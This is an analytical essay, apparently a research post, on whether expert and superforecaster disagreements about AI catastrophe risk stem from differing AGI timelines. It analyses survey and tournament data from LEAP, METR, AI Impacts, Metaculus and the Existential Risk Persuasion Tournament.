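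The consequences of rapid progress, by contrast, are part of its effect. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten biggest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. If such governments took more risks with AI, that would be one way rapid progress makes AI more dangerous.

Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down needs the causal estimate, but the conditional forecast is probably more useful for explaining why people's risk estimates differ. Someone who becomes convinced that progress will be fast should usually also expect what tends to come with it, such as races. How much their risk estimate should rise depends on what convinced them.

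A scenario for 2030 also covers only part of a timeline. If two people both assume slow progress until 2030, one might still expect AGI in 2035 and the other in 2095. Their timelines can differ much less under the rapid scenario, in which AI has surpassed people at most tasks by the end of 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun asking AI models similar questions. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several models forecast how risks would change if capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. But Astral Codex Ten reports that an earlier generation of models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them.

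### Time to adapt

LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but in their written answers they disagreed about whether a catastrophe would follow, which at today's population means more than 800 million deaths. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into requiring protective measures before that happened.

That hope depends on the warnings coming early enough. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, so in a rapid world AI would probably surpass people before the first serious warning. The panelists weren't assuming rapid progress when they gave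 these dates, and faster progress might also bring accidents forward. But it would leave less time to respond to them.

Governments might act before a disaster. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median chance of 50% that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panelists who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both models had already been released, so the suspension didn't count toward the forecast, but it suggests that governments can intervene before a catastrophe.

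### Two groups at the same pace

A direct test of the timelines explanation would compare groups within one scenario. If experts and superforecasters both assumed rapid progress and still gave different risks, the pace to 2030 couldn't explain the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth round gives catastrophe forecasts for each scenario only for experts as a whole, not for superforecasters or separate professions. Superforecasters on this panel are not complacent about AI in general, since their median forecast for the smaller disasters, with no pace assumed, was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

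In 2025, METR worked with the institute on a pilot survey that did compare the groups under shared assumptions. It covered eight experts and ten superforecasters. All eight experts had some experience of forecasting AI trends, and five had academic training or research experience in the field. METR warns that they don't represent AI experts in general.

The participants forecast whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. METR measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines the computing power that goes into a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much power for the same performance, effective compute is four times higher. Progress would count as three times faster if effective compute grew by the same factor or more in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years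 from 2018 to 2024.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Participants then forecast it again, assuming that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only slightly, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the disagreement about acceleration therefore seems to have been about whether AI would soon be able to do such research.

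Other assumptions didn't produce the same agreement. Assuming better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. When asked to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

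Participants also forecast four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within one year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The median superforecaster gave each event less than a 0.5% chance, while the median expert gave each more than 18%.

This gap did not shrink when everyone assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, which suggests that different views about acceleration don't explain it. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the experts' estimates remained many times higher. The superforecasters' estimates rose only slightly in absolute terms because they had started so low.

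However, the two groups may have imagined different scenarios. In their written answers, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on whether it had. Some of the remaining gap could therefore reflect disagreement about when AGI will arrive. But superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such events, because of physical and technical barriers and because people would intervene. The survey had 18 participants, and their answers differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, so the medians could easily change in a larger survey. Still, it is hard to attribute a 36-fold gap to timing when both groups were assuming much faster progress.

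### Risk by year of arrival

In *Forecasting thread*, the forum user elifland (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in each of several periods. Their responses are close to the r(t) in the formula for total risk. The catastrophe had no deadline, so the exposure effect doesn't influence the answers.

The thread later became a Metaculus forecasting question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022). The table shows elifland's answers and the Metaculus forecasts as of November 2025. It also shows figures for 2027, 2035, 2050 and 2080 from McAleese's straight-line model, which starts at 50% in 2022 and falls by one percentage point a year.

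| Arrival | elifland | Metaculus | McAleese's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 28% | 37% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 16% | 22% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 15% | about 0% |

All three estimates fall as the arrival date gets later, but at very different rates. On Metaculus, most of the drop comes before the 2040s, and further delay barely lowers the estimate. In McAleese's model, the risk falls steadily until it reaches zero in 2072.

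To explain such a gentle decline, elifland starts from a 50% chance that things go well. That includes a 10% chance that ordinary precautions are enough, in which case delay hardly matters. Another 20% is for success mainly through hard technical work, where extra years help, partly because more people have time to join the field. The last 20% is for success through technical work with a lot of help from governments or agreements between developers. Delay might help in this case by giving the world more warnings, or hurt if future leading developers care less about safety than today's do.

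Changing the timelines while keeping each set of risks shows how much timing matters. In 2022 elifland put 9% on AGI arriving before 2030, 28% on the 2030s, 25% on the following two decades and 38% on later years. Compare that with someone who puts 50% on arrival before 2030, 30% on the 2030s and 20% on the following two decades. Moving from the later timelines to the earlier ones would raise the total risk:

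- from about 50% to 57% with elifland's risks;
- from about 22% to 37% with the forecasts on Metaculus;
- from about 20% to 38% with McAleese's model.

This drastic change in timelines doesn't double the risk, but switching from the Metaculus forecasts to elifland's while keeping the later timelines more than doubles it.

Most others who answered in the thread agreed that a later arrival would be safer. The median risk was about 70% for an arrival between 2025 and 2030 and about a third for one after 2060, though at least two people gave a higher risk for the latest arrivals than for the earliest. Even when people assumed an arrival in the same decade, the 2030s, their answers ranged from 3% to 96%, so almost the entire range of disagreement remained.

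The people who answered in the thread had chosen to discuss AI risk, and someone who thought the subject silly would probably have ignored it. One reader asked which definition of AGI to use, and nobody replied. On Metaculus, forecasters can't expect to collect points after an existential catastrophe, so the scoring gives them no reason to avoid an answer that is much too low. The thread and Metaculus are better evidence that people expect risk to fall with delay than of how steeply it falls.

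### What a year of delay is worth

McAleese used the falling line to work out whether delaying superintelligent AI would reduce *total* existential risk, including the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and other technologies. In the model, a superintelligent system that pursues what people want could remove those other dangers. A delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also leaves the world exposed to the other dangers for longer.

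The starting risk of 50% is McAleese's guess. McAleese thinks the risk could be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment research. The philosopher Toby Ord puts existential risk from AI this century at 10%, assuming humanity makes a serious effort to reduce it. Some alignment research existed in 2022, but not much, so McAleese chose a figure between the two.

The decline of one point a year amounts to guessing that the problem would take about 50 years to solve. Progress might slow once researchers have solved the easier problems, or speed up as more people join the field and researchers learn what kind of system they will have to make safe. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, so the decline is steady.

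McAleese uses Ord's estimates for the risks of delay. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. Nuclear war and climate change each have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. With other environmental damage and natural pandemics, the total is about 0.003 percentage points a year. A year of alignment research removes about 300 times as much risk. McAleese concludes that, if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligent AI by 1,000 years without adding much risk from them. In the straight-line model, though, waiting more than 50 years would bring no further benefit, because the AI risk would already be zero.

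New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Adding other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, brings the total to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Because these estimates are similar, McAleese leaves open whether delaying AI would help. If the other risks are larger than the risk from AI, or growing, it might be better to build superintelligent AI sooner.

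But comparing totals makes delay look worse than it does in the rest of the model, because the choice depends on how much each risk changes in a year. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08 points a year, roughly a twelfth of the one point that a year of alignment research is assumed to remove. Delay would still be safer even if the gains from research shrank considerably over time. If each year removed 2% of the remaining AI risk, the first year would still remove one point, and the yearly reduction would stay above 0.08 points for about 125 years. The guess about how much a year of research helps matters more, because hurrying would be safer if that year removed only 0.05 points.

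None of this is a reason to think that AI itself is less dangerous if it comes early. A person could favour building AI quickly because of engineered pandemics and still believe that doing so makes an AI catastrophe more likely. They would welcome short timelines but give a higher estimate of AI risk if they expected them.

LEAP's experts don't seem to expect powerful AI to reduce other dangers much this century. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. Under slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. With an AI risk of 2%, that implies a total of nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5%. These 5% figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people, and they depend on what people count as an AI catastrophe. Panelists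 who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

### Could an early arrival be safer?

Some arguments for an early arrival concern the danger from AI itself, including one about spare computing power. If the world has plenty of cheap computers but lacks an idea needed for advanced AI, whoever finds that idea could build a very powerful system almost immediately, with little chance to study weaker versions first. If the idea comes while computing power is scarce, progress has to wait for more hardware. elifland accepts that, on some assumptions, longer timelines could leave less time with strong systems, but Forethought thinks the climb to superhuman AI would probably be slower if it started later. The disagreement is partly about whether ideas or hardware will hold progress back.

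Cheap computing also leads McAleese to worry about a hardware overhang, in which many groups could build dangerous systems. McAleese argues that inspectors could watch a few large laboratories more easily, and that competition between them would probably be less intense than between dozens. In the worst case, anyone could build a superintelligent system on a personal computer. Large laboratories could try to build one first by spending heavily on hardware, but this would leave less time for alignment research, and McAleese thinks it could easily raise the risk. Slower hardware progress would keep the number of developers small without losing that time, but it would be difficult to achieve because chip makers have strong reasons to keep improving their products.

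A war between major powers, or conflict over resources as the climate changes, could break out during a delay and would make it harder for governments and laboratories to cooperate on AI safety. This is a reason to make agreements while relations are fairly good, but it isn't obviously a reason to build the technology sooner, because racing to build it might itself damage those relations.

People may also become better at solving the problem. McAleese considers whether genetic engineering could produce much more intelligent people over the next few decades. They would speed up AI development as well as alignment research, so the benefit isn't certain. McAleese thinks safety would probably gain more, because developers can build powerful AI by trial and error, while making it safe may take unusual foresight.

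Someone who finds the arguments that an early arrival is safer nearly as strong as the argument that a later one allows more preparation will have a fairly flat r(t), like elifland's. That person can think the risk is very high and expect AGI very soon without the short timeline adding much to their risk estimate.

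## How closely do timelines and risk estimates go together?

If people think advanced AI is more dangerous when it arrives early, those who expect it soonest should give the highest risk estimates. To test this, researchers must ask each survey respondent for both an arrival date and a probability of catastrophe, then compare the two.

The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, ran such a survey in February 2026. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. One question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

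The organisers also asked for the year by which AGI would be 50% likely. They defined AGI as one or more AI systems able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. Automation had to be feasible, but employers didn't have to have adopted it. The median year was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036.

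### What the correlation means

Attendees who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25). A correlation of −1 would mean that all the answers fell on a straight line, with risk falling as the date got later, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. About 6% of the variance in the risk estimates (r squared) is associated with differences in dates.

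With only 59 people, a correlation this weak could be due to chance. The Fisher transformation, a standard way to find the margin of error, converts r into a number whose uncertainty is easier to calculate:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = −0.255, with a standard error of 1/√(59 − 3) = 0.134

Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side and converting back gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.48 to 0.01, so the true association could be anything from moderately strong to none.

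Even a weak correlation can go with a steep slope. The correlation measures how tightly the answers cluster around a line, while the slope measures how much the risk changes with each year. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 24 percentage points for risk. For dates it was probably about four years, judging from the middle half of the answers. The slope is then

0.25 × 24 / 4 = 1.5 percentage points a year.

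On average, attendees who expected AGI five years sooner put the risk seven or eight percentage points higher. That is about 1.5 points a year, a little more than McAleese's guess of one. If this trend continued to 2050, the median date for AGI among LEAP's experts, the average risk estimate would be about 10% instead of 34%. So a difference of 15 or 20 years in timelines could, in principle, produce a very large gap between groups. But nobody at the Summit named a year after 2045, LEAP defines AGI differently, and given the uncertainty in r, the slope could be anything from zero to almost three points a year.

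Every date attendees gave leaves at least 55 years before 2100, so the exposure effect can explain little of the correlation unless the danger builds up over time. If the correlation is real, it more likely reflects the belief that early arrival leaves too little time to prepare, or a general pessimism that affects both answers.

Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards putting in less. One reader of the results pointed out that the question was ambiguous, because some people may have assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one. That ambiguity would explain the difference between the two groups only if they read the question differently.

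### A group that mostly agrees about dates

The Summit survey was unlikely to find a strong correlation between timelines and risk estimates, because 73% of respondents thought AGI at least 50% likely by the end of 2035. When most people give similar dates, the dates can't explain much of their disagreement about anything else, a problem statisticians call *range restriction*.

Imagine a survey of a broader group whose dates are spread three times as widely, with a standard deviation of 12 years. Suppose that risk still falls by 1.5 points a year and that people's answers scatter around the line as much as before. The correlation would then be

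3r / √(1 − r² + 9r²) = −0.61

and differences in dates would go with about 37% of the variance in risk estimates, up from 6%. Each person's view of how timing affects danger would be the same as at the Summit. The calculation magnifies the uncertainty too, since the 95% interval becomes about −0.85 to 0.02. It shows that a weak correlation at the Summit is compatible with a strong one elsewhere, but it can't show that the strong one exists.

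The calculation also assumes that dates alone decided who attended, but people came because they work on existential risk, and most people in that field already think the risk is high. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 and sees little danger in it would probably work on something else, so the attendees with late dates would mostly be people who are worried anyway. Leaving out the unworried ones makes the relationship between dates and risk estimates look flatter than it is.

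Critics had other objections to the guest list. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of that cluster, and then presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another critic listed five schools of thought that the organisers might have neglected when inviting people, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee replied that about half of those schools were decently represented.

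An organiser accepted that the group was selected, but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos. These objections mostly concern the averages, but they also affect the correlation. If people in one circle take both their timelines and risk estimates from the same few writers, the 59 answers contain fewer than 59 independent opinions, and the correlation's interval of −0.48 to 0.01 is too narrow.

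Attendees also interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but gave disempowerment a significant chance, adding that it might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future. Differences like these make risk estimates vary in ways that timelines can't explain, which weakens the correlation. Imprecise answers about timelines would weaken it further.

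### Dates and risk among AI researchers

Published AI researchers disagree far more about dates, so they provide a better test. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

In October 2023, researchers sent a survey to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not its risks, and the researchers offered payment for replies. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

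In these surveys, HLMI meant unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much stricter standard than in the 2014 survey. Some respondents named the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Others gave the probability of HLMI within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047.

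People asked to name years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, while people asked to give probabilities for set years reached it after 34. People were randomly assigned a format, so much of the variation in dates comes from how the question was asked rather than from what people believe about AI.

Nearly all respondents also estimated how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run. Assuming that HLMI would exist at some point, they divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean was 9%.

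This question is a good test of the preparation effect because it assumes HLMI arrives and sets no deadline. If researchers who expect HLMI sooner gave higher probabilities, they would either believe that haste is dangerous or be more pessimistic in general.

Grace and colleagues report timelines and risk estimates in separate sections and do not correlate them. Anyone could calculate the correlation, because the anonymised responses are public (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). Tom Adamczewski has published code for analysing them (*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). Almost 1,700 people gave both an HLMI date and a probability of an extremely bad outcome, so a correlation of −0.25, for example, would have a 95% interval of about −0.29 to −0.21. An analyst would need to treat the two question formats separately to keep the format effect out of the result.

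A smaller, more recent poll at least limits how closely short timelines and pessimism could go together. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results of Cybernews's October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers. About 47% thought that AGI, defined as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed or would arrive within two years. Only 29% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be somewhat or extremely negative. Even if all of those pessimists were among the people with very short timelines, more than a third of that group were not pessimists. They could still see a substantial chance of catastrophe, since someone can expect a good outcome on balance and give a terrible one a 10% chance.

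### Groups of researchers

Some comparisons between groups of researchers fit the timelines explanation. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than other respondents and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. But where people studied could affect both answers through other factors, such as the media they read or the kind of research they do. Within each region, people who expect HLMI earlier might be no more worried than anyone else.

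The survey also asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with five options from "very little" to "a great deal". About 10% chose the top option, which described the subject as a particular interest. Among those who chose the lowest two, for whom the subject had at most come up in conversation a few times, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

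AI Impacts uses this result to show that the 5% median doesn't come from people who are preoccupied with AI risk. The result also counts somewhat against the idea that thinking about the subject raises people's estimates. In the 2025 survey, by contrast, the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned.

However, "all respondents" includes the people who had thought little, so the comparison hides part of any difference between those people and the rest. People with a particular interest are only a tenth of the sample, so they could give far higher estimates without moving the overall median. The comparison also covers only risk, so it doesn't show whether people who think more about the subject expect HLMI sooner. The 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked how much respondents had thought about HLMI's date, and those answers would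 be more useful to compare with timelines.

A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) worried that unconcerned researchers might not have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies that the vague invitation gave them little reason to stay away, and that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. If unconcerned researchers did stay away and also expected HLMI late, their absence would weaken the correlation between HLMI dates and risk estimates, as similar absences probably did at the Summit.

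Adding a 100-year deadline lowered risk estimates only slightly in the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues randomly gave respondents different versions of the question about extinction or disempowerment. The mean estimate was 16.2% without a deadline and 14.4% for the next 100 years, a figure quoted in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). On average, respondents therefore placed nearly nine-tenths of the risk within a century. They expected HLMI around 2047, so a deadline in the 2120s gave them little reason to lower their estimates.

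AI researchers may also differ from LEAP's experts about whether faster progress is dangerous. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, while 39% chose a faster one. Some of those who chose faster progress may have been thinking of its benefits and still considered it riskier. But if many researchers think faster progress is harmless or helpful, their timelines and risk estimates would probably be only loosely connected.

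### Four surveys in eight years

The surveys provide a second test, because average timelines changed a lot between them. If expecting AI sooner makes people more worried, average risk estimates should have risen as the forecast dates moved closer. Sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Each date is when the average forecast reached a 50% chance. *Full automation of labour* means machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

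| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio, a Hungarian news outlet that covered the results when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. Portfolio puts the 2022 date for HLMI at 2059, but Grace and colleagues give 2060.

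Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast date for HLMI hardly moved, and their date for full automation moved 28 years later. Yet their median probability of an extremely good outcome from HLMI fell from 20% to 10%, and the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 68%. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Researchers' views of the danger can evidently change for reasons other than timelines.

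In the about 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. If risk falls by one point for each year of delay, as McAleese guessed, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome should have risen by about 13 points. Instead, the median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The share of people who gave at least 10% also fell, from 48% to 38%.

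On average, researchers gave less probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the fall in their average risk estimate doesn't mean they had become more optimistic overall. But that fall came with the largest change in timelines in the series, on a question where a preparation effect should have produced a rise.

The next survey fits the timelines explanation better. By December 2024 the forecast date for HLMI had moved another five years closer, and the median probability of extinction or disempowerment had doubled from 5% to 10%. Those percentages come from the general question, which sets no deadline and is worded differently from the question about HLMI's long-run outcomes, so the 10% doesn't continue that earlier series.

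Opinion also changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, including 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Across all three versions of the question, about 47% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, compared with 51% in 2024. A difference of four or five percentage points in a sample this large is probably not due to chance, but most researchers' estimates may not have changed much.

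### Why the surveys can't show cause

For each survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published recently rather than following the same group, so newcomers could change the average without anyone changing their mind. In 2023 it also expanded from two venues to six, but this probably doesn't explain the changes, because respondents from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

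The survey's response rate fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because their employers have been publishing less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample. If the people closest to frontier systems drop out of the sample, the survey could become less informative about their views as those views become more interesting.

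Similar samples can also give quite different answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016 and 2022. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% in that survey and 5% in both AI Impacts surveys. A change from 5% to 10% between two surveys is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

Even if the same people had answered every time, other things changed along with their timelines. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out, two open letters warning about AI got wide publicity, and governments began to discuss regulation. A researcher might conclude that HLMI would come sooner and also that the world was taking the danger more seriously. Then p(t) would move to earlier years while r(t) fell, and the two changes could cancel out in the total. The 2023 results are compatible with a preparation effect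 that something else outweighed, but they count against a strong effect that appears whenever timelines shorten.

### People who changed their dates

Following the same people over time avoids the problem of changing samples. Several forecasters have publicly moved their dates in both directions. A chart compiled in April 2026 includes people who had given at least two forecasts of AGI or something close to it. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, most of those who revised moved their dates later, including Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Everyone on the chart who revised between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. The compiler had to judge whether people's definitions were similar enough to compare, and rounded the forecasts to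 four points in time.

AI Futures has continued in that direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites its November 2026 update, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid increase in AI capabilities as AI systems take over the work of improving AI.

If timelines drive risk estimates, these people's risk estimates should have fallen in 2025 and risen again in 2026. Their public statements are too imprecise to show whether this happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which compiles estimates from other sources, gave Amodei's figure as 10% to 25% in 2025, and Axios later reported it as 25%. These figures show no fall after he moved his timeline later, but we can't tell from a range and a single number whether he changed his mind.

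International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that people had expected AI in decades or centuries, but it might come in just a few years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his risk estimate as 20%, with no earlier figure to compare it with.

Some recent warnings concern how soon the danger might come rather than how large it is in total. Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. His earlier range of 10% to 20% had no deadline, so he could hold both views without having become more worried overall. The same month, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of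 control very soon. Christiano's figure in *The AI Risk Spectrum* was 46%, and his new statement could mean he expects the same danger earlier.

We also shouldn't expect small revisions to timelines to change people's risk estimates much. In elifland's figures, moving AGI from the late 2020s to the 2030s barely lowers the risk, and someone who gives round numbers might not report the change. The Metaculus forecasts imply a much larger drop, but only if the whole forecast moves from one period to the other. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2195. With a range that wide, moving the median by a year or two shifts only part of the probability from one period to the other.

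LEAP may already have better evidence in its records. In spring 2026, the same panel gave dates for AGI in one round and probabilities of an AI catastrophe in the next. Matching each panelist's two answers would show how closely dates and risk estimates correlate among several hundred people whose dates differ by decades. Asking both questions again would show whether panelists who change their dates also change their risk estimates.

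## How much of the gap in the 2022 forecasting tournament can timelines explain?

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters answered the same questions about AI risk and about when advanced AI would arrive. A rough estimate from their answers is that different timelines could explain more than half of the gap between their risk estimates for 2030, but probably less than half of the gap for 2100.

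### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reverses those two numbers, but 88 superforecasters forecast AI catastrophe, so there must have been more than 80 of them.

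Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the tournament's four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone revised again. In the last stage, each team saw what the other teams had forecast. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, and explained their reasoning in writing.

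The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will forecast, and those who come closest score best. They also paid cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful.

About 30 people forecast AI risk as domain experts. Karger says the organisers looked for people who publish in their field, or who work in industry and have a strong record on frontier topics. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about people who build frontier systems.

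The gap between the two groups might also have been wider if everyone invited had taken part. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. The most worried experts may have chosen to spend the 50 or so hours the tournament took on something else.

### Three dates

These are the median forecasts that Hadshar reports, with the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters':

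| Outcome and group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Ratio | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| AI extinction, domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

If the groups disagreed only about timing, the ratio between their estimates should fall towards 1 as the date moves later. For catastrophe, the ratio falls steeply between 2030 and 2050 but hardly changes between 2050 and 2100. This suggests that the groups disagree about both timing and the danger itself.

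The steep fall in the ratio after 2030 depends on very small numbers. The median superforecaster put the risk of catastrophe by 2030 at 1 in 10,000. If that estimate had been 1 in 1,000, the ratio for 2030 would be 3.5, and the gap would seem to widen with time. Karger points out that there is very little research on how well people forecast such unlikely events, partly because they so rarely happen. The ratios for 2050 and 2100 are more reliable.

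For extinction, the ratio is still falling in 2100, so timing may matter more for the worst outcome. But this could reflect how long extinction would take after AGI arrives rather than when AGI arrives. A superforecaster who expects AGI in 2060 and thinks any extinction would take another century would give a very low probability of extinction by 2100 without having long timelines.

### When the two groups expected AGI

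The tournament's AGI question asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm, by a given date, that AGI exists. This avoids an argument about benchmarks, but participants had to guess what would convince him. Hadshar gives the median answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*:

| Bostrom affirms AGI by | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
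| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Ratio | 9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The experts had shorter timelines than the superforecasters. Another question was when a single AI system would be able to do four things, including pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to expose the machine) and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* quickly. The median expert said 2046 and the median superforecaster said 2060. The median forecasts for when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers were 2038 for experts and 2050 for superforecasters.

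One team wrote in its notes that people disagreed over dates because they looked back over different periods. Some of its members extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others considered about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI. The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out, and McCluskey encountered many superforecasters who also suspected that the latest progress was another round of hype.

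### Dividing up the gap

The method we used for Ana and Ben splits each ratio of the experts' risk forecast to the superforecasters' into a factor for AGI's arrival and a factor for conditional risk. For 2030, the ratio is 35, and arrival contributes a factor of 9, or 62% of the gap on a log scale. For 2050, arrival accounts for 42%. For 2100, it accounts for only 9%, because both groups thought AGI would probably have arrived by then.

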